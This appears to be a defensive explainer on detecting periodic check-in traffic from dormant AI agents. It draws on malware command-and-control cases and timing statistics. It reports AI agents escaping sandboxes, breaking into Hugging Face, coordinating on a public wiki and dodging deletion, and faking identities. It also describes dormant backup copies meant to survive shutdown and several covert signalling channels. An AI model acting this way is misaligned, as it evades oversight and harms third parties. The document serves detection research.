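# Periodic check-in traffic from dormant AI agents and how beacon detection finds it

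## What a dormant agent is and why it might check in

Beaconing is short, repeated network contact from one machine to another to check for new instructions. Much remotely controlled malware works this way. A program on an infected computer connects to a server that its operator controls. If it finds no new instructions, it disconnects and tries again minutes or hours later. Security teams have long searched network logs for this pattern.

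AI risk researchers have described a copy of an AI agent that does no work until it receives a signal to start. Such a copy might produce the same regular check-ins because it keeps looking for the signal. No confirmed example was known as of early December 2026, so most of the evidence on detection comes from malware and ordinary AI agents. How well that evidence applies to a dormant agent depends on how the agent would be built.

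### Running, idle and stored

An AI agent consists mainly of a model and a program around it. The model is a very large file of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the organisation Arcadia Impact, points out that a model alone is not an agent. The surrounding program, which the study calls the orchestration layer, splits a goal into sub-tasks, sets the order of tool use and runs the loop that carries the work forward.

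An agent's parts can be on different machines. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code runs on the user's computer and works on the files there, but sends every reasoning step to a model on Anthropic's servers. The agent's memory is also stored separately. When a session closes, its history goes into ordinary databases. A restarted program can read it back, so an agent can stop for a month and then carry on.

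A running agent is using a model, either on local graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that most large models need) or at a provider. It uses expensive hardware, and if the model is remote, it sends a stream of requests. An idle agent does neither, because its model is unloaded and only a small watcher program is running. The watcher occasionally checks for a signal and starts everything else when it finds one. A stored agent is a set of files on a disk or in a cloud account. None of its code is running, so something outside the agent has to start it.

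A *dormant agent* is an idle or stored copy of an AI agent that does no work until a *trigger*, such as a message, event or date, restarts it. When a watcher looks for the trigger over the network, each look is a *check-in*, or beacon: a short outgoing connection made only to find out whether there is anything to do. Checking in repeatedly is called polling. Some dormant agents would not poll and would send nothing while they wait, so a network defender would have no check-ins to detect.

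### The backup that waits

The dormant-backup scenario appears in a March 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on AI systems that could run hacking campaigns for weeks or months without human supervision. The institute's researchers list strategies such a system could use to survive if its operators lost control of it. One is "agent failover", in which backup copies stay dormant and start only after defenders have destroyed the working ones. The researchers imagine these copies in compromised but unused cloud accounts, inside innocuous-looking applications, or in cold storage with automated revival triggers. Each would carry what it needs to rebuild the whole deployment. Elsewhere they mention lightweight scripts that revive machines that have dropped out.

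The researchers expect placing copies in advance to work better than copying under pressure, since moving hundreds of gigabytes quickly is difficult and visible on the network. They present the strategies as speculative illustrations and do not claim to know which would be effective or even feasible. They naively extrapolated capability trends and arrived at 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when systems able to do all of this might exist.

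A backup of this kind needs a way to detect that the working copies are gone. It can either wait for a signal from outside or check for one itself. Checking is easier on most networks because firewalls usually block unexpected incoming connections but allow ordinary outgoing web connections.

Malware has the same constraint. It receives instructions through a channel called command and control, or C2. *Command & Control* (Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja, 2014), a review of how attackers build these channels and how defenders find them, describes C2 as the step in which the compromised system contacts the attackers to collect instructions and pass on what it has gathered. The review also covers malware that waits for a condition to be met, such as a date range, a particular username, the presence of a certain file, or a command sent over the control channel. Checking a condition requires traffic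 only if the condition lies elsewhere on the network.

For a failover, the trigger could also be a message that stops appearing, such as a routine one from the working copies. In a network log, this would look much the same as waiting for a message to arrive, because the watcher makes the same connection at the same interval and only treats the answer differently.

The March report also makes a comparison with beaconing, but for an agent that is running. It describes an implant, a small program inside a victim's network that gathers information and runs tools while a model elsewhere does the reasoning. The implant would have to stay in contact with this "remote brain", much as conventional malware beacons to its controller. Its traffic carries questions, results and new orders, so the volume should vary with the work. A dormant agent's check-ins carry almost nothing and should vary little,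 which makes them smaller but also more repetitive.

### Why the watcher can be tiny

The same report compares the file sizes of models and malware. A selection:

| File | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | 964 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 812 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 65 GB |
| The same 32-billion model, compressed | 19.9 GB |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters, compressed | 3.82 GB |
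| Malware of the Volt Typhoon hacking group | 6.25 MB |
| WannaCry ransomware (its installer) | 3.6 MB |
| Stuxnet, the worm that hit Iranian nuclear facilities | 0.5 MB |

At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so 480 billion parameters take about 960 GB. Compression stores each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of quality, and shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model to about 4 GB. Even that is roughly a thousand times the size of the WannaCry installer, and the largest model in the table is more than 250,000 times the installer's size.

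A watcher belongs at the malware end of the table or below it. It has to fetch one item, compare it with the previous answer and, if the two differ, start another program, none of which takes a model or a GPU. The part that does the reasoning accounts for all the bulk, and it is an inert file while the agent is dormant.

A defender who can inspect the machine can therefore look for the model's large weights file. The March report lists odd file sizes, GPU use and storage artefacts among the clues that make AI systems easier to detect than conventional malware. Network logs help much less, because the weights crossed the network only once, when they arrived, perhaps months ago. If the model is publicly available, the weights may not be on the machine yet. The dormant copy could consist of just the orchestration program and its memory, and download the weights after waking.

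A dormant backup agent needs a signal from outside to know whether copies on other continents are still running. Without one, it can guess or act on a date fixed in advance, however well it reasons locally. Some argue that AI will make check-ins obsolete, because models of 1 to 10 billion parameters might fit on a compromised machine and make tactical decisions there without contacting a controller. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up from the same institute, expect that AI-powered malware could operate with little or even no command and control. The March report gives reasons for doubt. Small models tend to perform substantially worse, they still use computing power and leave files behind, and they may need outside connections to fetch tools. An attacker may also not want to leave model weights where defenders can seize them.

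### One check-in, step by step

Suppose a watcher on an office computer looks at a certain web page about once an hour.

The check-in starts with a name lookup. The watcher has the name of a site but needs its numerical address, so the computer queries a server of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. In an office, the company often runs this server, which can log both the name and the machine that requested it. Computers store the answers for a while, so some check-ins skip the lookup.

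The computer then opens a connection by sending a small packet to the address. The remote server acknowledges it, and the computer acknowledges in turn. Before any content moves, the two ends perform an encryption handshake, in which they agree on keys and the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. The computer usually sends the site's name unencrypted during the handshake, so equipment along the route can read it. The certificate is often the largest item sent in the whole exchange.

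The watcher sends its request, a few hundred encrypted bytes. The server returns either the same page as an hour ago or a short status code meaning that the page has not changed. Both ends close the connection, and the watcher waits again. The whole exchange might take less than a second and use a few kilobytes.

When the trigger appears, the check-in is identical to earlier ones until the answer arrives. The answer differs only slightly, but what happens next on the machine is completely different.

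Few organisations keep the packets themselves for long. Many have their routers write a *flow record* instead, a log line that shows which machine contacted which address, when, for how long and with how many bytes. The content is gone. A basic flow record does not hold the site's name either, though the DNS log may. Four of the check-ins above might leave the following lines (the figures are invented):

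| Start | From | To | Duration | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:07 | PC 17 | Server A | 0.3 s | 1.1 kB | 4.6 kB |
| 03:02:41 | PC 17 | Server A | 0.3 s | 1.1 kB | 4.6 kB |
| 03:58:15 | PC 17 | Server A | 0.4 s | 1.1 kB | 4.6 kB |
| 05:01:30 | PC 17 | Server A | 0.3 s | 1.1 kB | 4.6 kB |

Each line looks ordinary on its own, but the gaps between them are similar, at about 63, 56 and 63 minutes, and the byte counts never change. The time between two successive check-ins is the *polling interval*, here close to an hour. *Jitter* is random variation added to that interval, here a few minutes either way. At this rate the watcher adds about 24 lines a day to a log that, at a large company, may grow by millions.

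Gardiner and colleagues recommend two ways to search such logs. A defender can match names and addresses against lists of known malicious ones, or learn what is normal for the network and look for anomalies, of which they mention periodic beaconing first. Lists work only for infrastructure that somebody has already reported. A dormant agent with its own address would not be on any list, and if it used a popular public service, blocking that service's address would hardly be practical. The defender is then left mostly with the timing and size of the traffic, and plenty of harmless software also polls on a timer.

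### What anyone has actually observed

Bollinger and colleagues investigated what traces an AI system outside human control would leave. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners from fields including security, open-source investigation and AI safety. The more dramatic of their two threat models is the "power-seeking agent", which escapes its developer's control and accumulates computing power, money or other resources in ways that lead to significant harm.

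Their summary lists twelve observable traces and rates each for feasibility and for value to a defender. Public transcripts of AI systems misbehaving and output that goes far beyond the assigned task rank highest, with high ratings on both. Outbound traffic to inference providers, the companies that run models on their own hardware and sell access to them, ranks third, with medium feasibility and high value. Unexpected external connections or replication, the entry closest to a check-in, ranks fifth, with high value but low feasibility unless regulators obtain access to the data. Activity at a non-human pace or around the clock ranks last because it is too easy to mimic.

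Among infrastructure traces, the study calls traffic to inference providers the most reliable detection point currently available. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, said a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, and some designs need seventy-two or more. Few organisations run such hardware at scale, so an agent that depends on a frontier model has to send its reasoning steps to one of a small number of destinations. The study acknowledges that legitimate developers now send large amounts of the same kind of traffic, and that anomalies show up only when the scale or timing is unusual.

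A dormant agent isn't reasoning, so it sends nothing to an inference provider, and this method could detect it only once it wakes. If the agent has its own weights and hardware, the method would miss it even then, because according to the study a fully local agent leaves close to zero external traces. While the agent waits, its check-in may be the only network traffic it sends.

According to the study, published in June 2026, its frameworks had not been validated against real incidents because none had been confirmed. That statement was out of date within weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests in July got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An independent investigation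 by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which attacked Hugging Face. The main intrusion there ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert on 19 July.

Experts disagree about whether this was loss of control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, says that significant events of this kind are already happening. A technology-law scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) objects that talk of agents "going rogue" wrongly suggests that the companies could have done little about it. They can both be right, because the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had authorised for more than a week, and the company stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model's weights once it understood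 what was happening. The June statement no longer holds for loss of control in general, but these events don't support the stronger claim of the full power-seeking model, in which an agent is established beyond its developer's reach.

The agents that OpenAI describes were running, not dormant, though some of their behaviour resembles a check-in. InfoQ (2026) reports that they set up command and control across public services, and one message on the board is a complaint about another group's "c2 heartbeats", repeated signs of life that arrived every one to three minutes. Another agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent then posted "GO" on the board. The post was a kind of trigger, but for an agent in the middle of a task. Two summer incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, both listed in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments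 in AI Safety* (2026), also involved agents at work. One created fake identities to get malware approved, and the other sent a false tip to the police. The agent in the case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November was also at work. Hindustan Times reports that it wrote scripts to copy outgoing email in secret but never ran them.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no dormant agents exist. A practitioner interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that security operations centres do not record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this does not help them stop it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe knowledge of the signatures and behaviour of offensive agents as "almost entirely lacking". An idle copy that had done no harm would give investigators even less reason to look. The malware record is still useful, even if the model is unlike anything defenders have met, because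 the agent's watcher is a separate, small conventional program that opens a connection on a timer. Defenders have years of data on such programs.

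## Where an agent can look for a wake-up signal, and who sees it looking

A dormant agent that polls for a wake-up signal has to connect to somebody else's computer. Each check-in can therefore leave a record both on the agent's own network and at the service that answers. If the signal appears in public, people without access to either log may also be able to read it.

Malware has collected its instructions from web addresses, blockchains, mailboxes and AI services. The closest case involving AI agents is a group of wikis where they left messages for one another in 2026, though those agents were active, not dormant. Both kinds of case help show what a watcher can see, because a service logs a connection in much the same way whatever program made it.

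### A web address

The simplest place for an agent to look is a server the attacker runs. The agent checks in with an ordinary web request, and the local network's logs record the server's name. Perhaps only one machine in the company ever contacts that server, which is a clue even before anyone studies the timing. Defenders can't normally read the server's own logs.

Raghuprasad (2026), in *NIK C2*, describes a recent example that Cisco's security research group, Talos, found in use. NIK C2 is a remote-control program for Windows that steals passwords and records keystrokes. It normally holds an encrypted connection open to its controller, but as a fallback it polls every 250 milliseconds, or about 346,000 times a day. An agent that checks once an hour would do so 24 times a day. Fast polling is of some use to an operator following a victim's keystrokes live, but a dormant agent has little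 need for it, so its traffic would be far harder to notice by volume.

A company can block a controller's name or address on its own network. The domain registrar can suspend the name for everyone, or the hosting company can shut down the server. Defenders sometimes take over the name and point it to a sinkhole, a server that records which machines still check in. Losing one address may not disconnect the malware, though. The NIK C2 implant can use addresses it receives while running, an encrypted list inside the program, or a fixed last-resort address.

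When an agent looks for its signal on a public site, the more detailed record of the visit belongs to the site's owner, who has no connection to the attacker. The local network's logs show only a connection to a site that other people also use, because encryption hides which page the machine requested. The site's access log records the page, the time, the visitor's address and the browser the visitor claimed to be using. The owner can delete the page, but first has to find out that the agent is checking it for a signal.

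#### The German wiki

From May to early July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on web-research tasks used DseWiki, an old German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board to trade answers to the tasks and tips for getting around restrictions. Nobody has reported that any of them waited there for a wake-up signal.

DseWiki, a German wiki, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Willison (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up. In the week from 16 June, the agents made around 13,000 edits. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July. The agents used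 3,700 different names, according to *Ars Technica*'s *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

Anyone could read these messages, because a wiki publishes its pages and usually their history. Yet outside researchers found the activity only in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters broke the story on 4 September, and NDTV also ran the report as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. More than 15,000 edits on a public site therefore went without public explanation for over two months after the busiest week.

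The researchers could also use the wiki's server logs, which were public, though most site owners keep theirs private. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also contained visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates these visits to 21 and 22 June, just before the activity stopped. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers took this as evidence that employees had found the message board and shut the agents down.

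Those visits are the part of the case most relevant to a dormant agent. Viewing a page doesn't change it, but the server logs the request, and in this case outsiders used such log entries months later to work out who had been looking. A dormant agent's check-ins would add a similar entry at each interval, always for the same page.

Detection is much harder for people without the logs. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. One volunteer had set his own AI agent to search for the odd names that the wiki agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. The volunteers could read the posts but could not tell who was running the agents, and much of what they found lacks independent confirmation. Their method also misses agents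 that only read, because those agents leave no text to search for. The trigger for such an agent could be a single harmless-looking sentence that somebody else posted.

Anyone monitoring the agents' own network would have struggled to catch them by destination. Fortune (2026) notes that they had permission to use the web, unlike the ones that broke into Hugging Face. A connection to a programmers' wiki is unremarkable for an agent doing web research, so detection would have had to rely on how often the agents returned or what they sent.

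Deleting pages did not stop the agents. On 19 June one posted a warning that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ", which would be deleted last. They could adapt because they were active. A simple program that checked only one page could not find a message moved to a new address unless it had been given that address too.

If a dormant agent is set to wake when a message stops appearing, a moderator who removes the page will wake it. Suspending the account or blocking the address has the same effect. Defenders who suspect this kind of trigger have good reason to identify the machines reading the page before they take it down.

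OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, and it called for more openness about such events, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). It later said it had not disclosed the activity because it did not consider it a security incident and had reported similar behaviour before, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected behaviour, including models that used software repositories or websites to share information. The European Commission has also confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki. A company that runs agents can keep records of their tasks and outgoing requests, but wiki owners and other outsiders learn what is in those records only if the company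 releases them.

#### What a large site notices

DseWiki was so quiet that one moderator could notice the spam. The Wikimedia Foundation's wikis, which include Wikipedia, are far busier. Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms* reports that OpenAI's agents made test edits on several of them and downloaded so much data that they contributed to a partial outage in May. Engineers notice an outage, but they wouldn't notice a check-in of a few kilobytes an hour. The foundation had reported in 2025 that bots generated 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic, so one more bot would be hard to pick out.

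The foundation also believes that the agents changed a citation tool's settings so that it would fetch data from other websites for them. When a service fetches a page on request, the destination site's log contains only the service's address. An investigator would need the service's own logs to trace the visit back to an agent.

### A blockchain

A blockchain is a public ledger, and computers around the world, called nodes, keep copies of it. To add an entry, someone signs it with a private key and pays a small fee. After that, nobody can quietly remove it. Bitcoin entries mostly record payments but have room for a little extra data. Ethereum and similar chains also store small programs called smart contracts, which can hold text that their owner updates.

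A trigger posted to a blockchain is permanently visible to everyone, along with the time it was posted and the account that paid for it. Reading the trigger adds nothing to the chain, because a node answers the request from its own copy, so there is no public list of who has looked at it.

An agent reading a blockchain needs access to a node. Running its own would mean downloading hundreds of gigabytes for Bitcoin and constantly exchanging data with other nodes, which would lose the advantage of a tiny watching program. The usual alternative is a node provider, a company that answers such requests over the web, or a block explorer, a website for looking up transactions. The check-in is then an ordinary encrypted web request with a short reply, and local logs show the provider's name. That name may be rare enough to investigate in an office with no cryptocurrency business, but it would mean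 little at a trading firm.

The provider's log records the source address, the time and the wallet or contract that the machine asked about. If investigators know which contract carries a trigger, a cooperative provider could give them a list of the source addresses that keep reading it. That list would be about as useful as a sinkhole and wouldn't require a seizure.

#### Glupteba and the Bitcoin ledger

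Glupteba was a network of about a million infected Windows computers when Google moved against it in December 2021. Each copy of the malware normally contacted a web server for orders. If defenders took the server down, the malware could look up transactions from certain Bitcoin wallets and decrypt a short piece of data in them to get the name of a new server. It would then get its orders from that server over the web, as before.

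Google disabled accounts and servers that the operators used and sued two alleged operators in New York. It later said the number of infected machines had fallen by 78%. The Bitcoin entries remained readable throughout. In December 2022, the industrial security company Nozomi Networks reported that a new campaign had started that June.

Nozomi's researchers took decryption keys from samples of the Glupteba malware and tried them on data in Bitcoin transactions. This gave them 15 wallet addresses and a history of the servers that the operators had used. The evidence was still there because Bitcoin's ledger is permanent, which had also protected Glupteba's channel. The evidence did not identify the victims, because the ledger doesn't record reads.

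#### EtherHiding and smart contracts

Attackers have since moved to smart contracts, a technique researchers call EtherHiding. The security company Guardio described it in 2023, when criminals were using it to deliver malicious code through hacked websites. In October 2025 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that North Korean hackers were also using it, the first government-backed attackers that Google's group had seen do so. The hackers used fake job interviews to persuade software developers to run a small program, which then fetched the next stage of the malware from a blockchain.

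The program used a read-only call, which cost nothing and created no transaction. Changing the stored content did require a transaction. Google's researchers counted more than 20 updates to one contract in its first four months, at an average cost of $1.37 each. With each update, the operators could redirect their malware, but they also left a dated public entry.

Those dates help investigators. Suppose a machine has been making small requests to a node provider for weeks and suddenly starts a large download. If a suspect contract changed a few minutes earlier, the two events are probably connected. The fee is another lead, because the money in the paying account came from somewhere, possibly an exchange that keeps records of who its customers are.

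A blockchain channel is easier to block than its decentralised design suggests. Google's researchers pointed out that the attackers reached the blockchain through conventional companies, which could observe or refuse the requests. Some of these companies acted quickly when the researchers contacted them, and others did not reply. A malicious program could switch to an unresponsive provider, so one company's refusal may not cut it off. An organisation can also block node providers on its own network if none of its staff need them.

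### A mailbox

A watcher can check an email account over a mail protocol such as IMAP by logging in, opening a folder and looking for new messages. It can also use the provider's web interface, either through the pages that people see or the programming interface behind them. Encrypted IMAP conventionally uses its own port, and flow records usually include port numbers, so the local network's logs identify the connection as mail. In the same logs, web access looks like any other visit to the provider.

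In many offices that provider also handles the company's own email. Local logs then show nearly every machine constantly connecting to the same hostnames, and a watcher's check-ins would be mixed in with those of the user's mail program, which also checks for new messages on a timer. Blocking the provider would cut off email for the whole staff.

In 2020, the antivirus company ESET reported that an espionage group called Turla had infected two foreign ministries and a national parliament with a program named ComRAT. ComRAT used Gmail as one of its two control channels. It opened Gmail's web interface with saved login cookies, checked the inbox and downloaded attachments containing encrypted commands, which came from accounts at other email providers. ESET noted that this avoided some security controls because the program did not contact any malicious domain.

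Later malware used an email account to communicate without sending any email. In February 2025, Elastic Security Labs reported on a program it named FINALDRAFT, which exchanged messages with its operators through the drafts folder of an Outlook account. An operator saved a command as a draft, and the malware read it, deleted it and saved its answer as another draft. A filter that scans incoming and outgoing mail would not have examined these drafts.

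ESET has since described another group, in research summarised in infosecge's *GopherWhisper*. The group has been active since at least November 2023 and used Outlook mailboxes, the chat services Discord and Slack, and the file-sharing site file.io as control channels. Infosecge warns that a company relying mainly on alerts for strange outgoing traffic would miss such malware, since all of those destinations are familiar.

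#### What the mail provider records

Unlike a public web page or a blockchain, a mailbox requires the agent to authenticate with a password, a saved cookie or an access token, so the provider can link each visit to an account. Sign-in logs typically record the time, the source address, the type of client and whether the attempt succeeded. An agent with a valid token does not have to sign in again for every check, so a month of polling may produce fewer sign-in entries than check-ins.

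Business services keep more detailed records. The audit log for Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, has an event called MailItemsAccessed. When a mail program synchronises a folder, the entry identifies the folder, and when a program opens individual messages, it identifies those messages. Each entry includes the source address and an identifier for the application. The log also records deletions, so removing a draft doesn't necessarily remove the evidence that it existed.

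In June 2023 a US federal agency used these records to spot an intrusion, when it noticed MailItemsAccessed events with an application identifier it did not recognise. Its report to Microsoft led to the discovery that Chinese hackers had been reading email at about 25 organisations. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI described the case that July. The hackers were stealing messages, but a program that kept opening a mailbox to look for a trigger could leave the same sort of entry. At the time, Microsoft reserved this log for customers with its premium licences. It extended access after the incident.

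Who can see an agent checking a mailbox depends on who controls the account. If the agent uses a stolen account at the victim's own company, the company's administrators can read the audit log. If the attacker opened the account, the log belongs to the attacker's account and only the provider can investigate further. The victim has only local traffic records. Some business services let a company restrict which organisations' accounts its machines may use, which prevents some of this activity without blocking email.

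The provider can cut the channel completely by suspending the account and cancelling its open sessions, and it can preserve the mailbox for investigators. Unlike a message on a wiki or blockchain, a trigger in a mailbox isn't public, so independent researchers can't come across it.

### An AI service

An AI service can supply a trigger in two ways. It can store a message that an operator left there, or its model can select an action based on a description of the situation. Malware researchers have found an example of each.

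#### SesameOp, where the service was a letterbox

Microsoft's incident responders found SesameOp in July 2025 while investigating attackers who had been inside an organisation's systems for months, and they published their findings that November. The program fetched encrypted commands, which could include an instruction to sleep, through OpenAI's Assistants API, which lets developers build assistants and store material for them. It carried out the commands on the infected machine and posted the results back in the same way.

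The attackers used the interface only for storage, and no model took part in any decision. An online notebook would have worked just as well. SesameOp resembles a dormant agent's watcher more closely than malware that uses AI more heavily does, because it was a small conventional program that repeatedly checked a reputable service for a message.

The local network's logs would show encrypted connections to OpenAI, which many offices now produce all day. OpenAI's records could connect the requests to an API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software. After a joint investigation with Microsoft, OpenAI disabled the key and the account behind it. OpenAI could see that the account had made only limited API calls and had not interacted with its models. Only the provider can find this clue, that an account stores and fetches messages without ever querying a model.

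#### CLOSEDQUORUM, where models choose the next step

CLOSEDQUORUM, another Windows program, has no operator's message to collect. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, calls it the first publicly documented Windows implant to hand moment-to-moment control to a panel of commercial models. The program queries up to four models in turn: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. Each must choose an action from a fixed menu that includes stealing data, injecting code into another program and making the implant persistent on the machine. The program counts the votes and performs the winning action. In a tie, it follows the first model in the order listed above that neither refused nor gave an unusable answer.

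Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used it against a victim. The copy its researchers examined had placeholders instead of API keys and a dummy address for reporting back. They worked out the decision loop by analysing the code and never saw the whole system run. Traces in the file connected its developer to criminal forum posts dating back to 2025. According to SC Media, the researchers think the developer meant to offer the program as a service, with each customer's keys added when it is built.

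CLOSEDQUORUM would be of little help to a dormant backup. It removes the human who picks the next step, but the backup would still need a trigger from outside.

Its connections would still stand out in some respects. Talos advises against relying on blocked domains, since AI providers and Discord, where the program sends its results, are legitimate services. It recommends looking for several behaviours together:

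- traffic to an AI provider's API from an unfamiliar Windows program
- similar requests to several models within a short time
- messages to a Discord webhook, an address that accepts automated posts, from the same program or machine, along with known malware techniques such as code injection

Ordinary flow records can't supply all of this. Detecting the first signal requires software running on the computer to match each network request to the program that made it. The second may be visible in DNS logs, because the four providers have different domain names, but a developer comparing models would produce similar lookups. Code injection happens inside the machine, so it doesn't appear in network logs. Network data alone would therefore give a defender little more than a reason to inspect the computer.

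The AI companies have a better view. SC Media reports that the program's prompts address each model as an "advanced malware strategist", so a provider that screens requests could recognise the purpose from the text. SesameOp's messages were encrypted, so their text did not reveal their purpose. A provider can refuse a request, limit the request rate or close the account. But all the providers in use would have to act to silence CLOSEDQUORUM completely, because any remaining models can still vote.

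Talos found the program without examining network traffic. It used a tool called CAIRN, which searches file metadata for embedded prompts, the addresses of AI providers and the logic that connects them, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*. A dormant agent's orchestration program would probably contain similar material, so this kind of search could find a stored copy that has never sent a check-in, provided someone has collected the file.

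#### Imitations and mixed traffic

Some malware only pretends to use an AI service. Akamai, a web delivery and security company, found a remote-control program that sent requests to a web address ending in the path that OpenAI and many other providers use for chat requests. The address led to a small function on Tencent's cloud, which returned encrypted instructions. Akamai's researchers suspect that the attackers chose the path because requests to it have become so common.

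The disguise was weak because the program sent only a block of encoded text. A normal request to such an interface names a model and includes a list of messages and an access key. Akamai looked at 151 genuine chat interfaces among its customers and found that all of their conversations resembled the standard format, even though no formal rule requires it.

Akamai recommends flagging requests to AI interfaces at unusual domains and inspecting them for missing or malformed fields. Inspecting the fields works only if a company decrypts its outgoing traffic or monitors it on the computer itself. Otherwise, the company can't see the path or the fields, only repeated connections to a Tencent address. The imitation belongs in the same category as the controllers' own web servers because no AI company sees the requests or can cut them off.

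A machine infected with NIK C2 contacts its controller, and the operator can also have it send prompts to OpenAI, for instance to analyse stolen data, and return the answers through the controller. OpenAI's log would then contain the victim's address instead of the attacker's. If the operator used one key on many infected machines, OpenAI would see a single account used from unrelated networks. Each victim would see only one computer in its own logs using a popular AI service, and some legitimate agents also contact such services on a timer.

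The table compares the four places for a watcher that only reads.

| Place | Local network's logs | Service operator's logs | What the public can see | How to cut the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | The site's name or address; often rare for an attacker's server, ordinary for a public site | Visitor's address, time and page; out of reach if the attacker runs the server | A trigger on a public page, but normally no visits | Delete the page, suspend the name or shut down the server |
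| Blockchain | A node provider or block explorer, unusual in many offices | Visitor's address, time and the wallet or contract requested | The trigger, its date and the paying account, permanently; no reads | Providers can refuse requests, but nobody can delete the entry |
| Mailbox | A mail provider, often the company's own | Account, source address, time and client; sometimes the messages opened | Nothing | The provider suspends the account and ends its sessions |
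| AI service | An AI provider, ordinary where staff use AI tools | Account or key, source address, time and request, though the text may be encrypted | Nothing | The provider disables the key or account |

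## Measuring how regular a machine's connections are

The simplest beacon detectors measure the time between a machine's connections. They group flow records by source-destination pair (one internal machine and one external address), sort each group by start time, and subtract each start time from the next. The method doesn't use the content of the traffic, so it works on encrypted connections, and it doesn't need a sample of the malware.

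Sometimes the pattern is obvious. In a training exercise, Active Countermeasures, a company that makes tools for finding malware traffic, lists the gaps between packets from one machine to a suspected controller. Of the first 24 gaps, 22 are between 1.05 and 1.09 seconds. The other two, 0.09 and 0.96 seconds, add up to about one ordinary gap, so an extra packet probably fell in the middle. A person can still see the pattern, but a program checking thousands of pairs of machines needs a measure that tolerates a few irregular gaps.

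### One sleeping laptop

Suppose a watcher on a laptop checks in about once an hour, and the laptop sleeps through two check-ins. The ten gaps between check-ins, in minutes, are 58, 60, 61, 59, 62, 60, 180, 60, 57 and 61. The table shows six measures of these gaps, where d1 to dn are the gaps. The last column shows the result if the long gap had been 60 minutes.

| Measure | Formula | With the 180 | With a 60 instead |
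|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (m) | (d1 + … + dn) / n | 71.8 | 59.8 |
| Standard deviation (s) | √[((d1 − m)² + … + (dn − m)²) / n] | 36.1 | 1.4 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | s / m | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Median (Q2) | the middle gap in order of size | 60 | 60 |
| Median absolute deviation (MAD) | the median distance of the gaps from Q2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowley skewness | (Q1 + Q3 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1) | 0 | 0 |

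The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their mean. Because it squares each distance, one extreme value can outweigh all the rest. The 180-minute gap is 108.2 minutes from the mean, and the square of that distance makes up about 90% of the total for all ten gaps. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the CV, so hourly check-ins can be compared with check-ins every minute. A CV of 0 means perfect regularity, and purely random contacts give about 1. The laptop's CV of 0.50 makes it look about halfway to random, although nine of its ten gaps are within three minutes of an hour.

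The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median, which is 60 here. The distances from 60 are 0 (three times), 1 (three times), 2 (twice), 3 and 120, so the MAD is 1. It would still be 1 if the longest distance were 12,000. Dividing the MAD by the median gives 0.017, which can be compared across different intervals, like the coefficient of variation (CV).

Bowley skewness measures lopsidedness on a scale from −1 to 1. Q1 and Q3 are the quartiles, the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the ordered list. Here they are 59 and 61, equally far from the median, so the skewness is 0. A timer with some random variation tends to stay near 0, while a mixture of many short gaps and a few long ones gives a positive value.

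Detectors use these robust measures because even a regular check-in can have a few irregular gaps. In one instalment of *Malware of the Day*, Active Countermeasures ran a beacon for 24 hours with a fixed interval of 30 seconds. The company counted 2,859 gaps of 30 seconds and one each of 2, 28 and 174 seconds. The CV is about 0.09, nearly all of it from the 174-second gap, while the MAD is 0.

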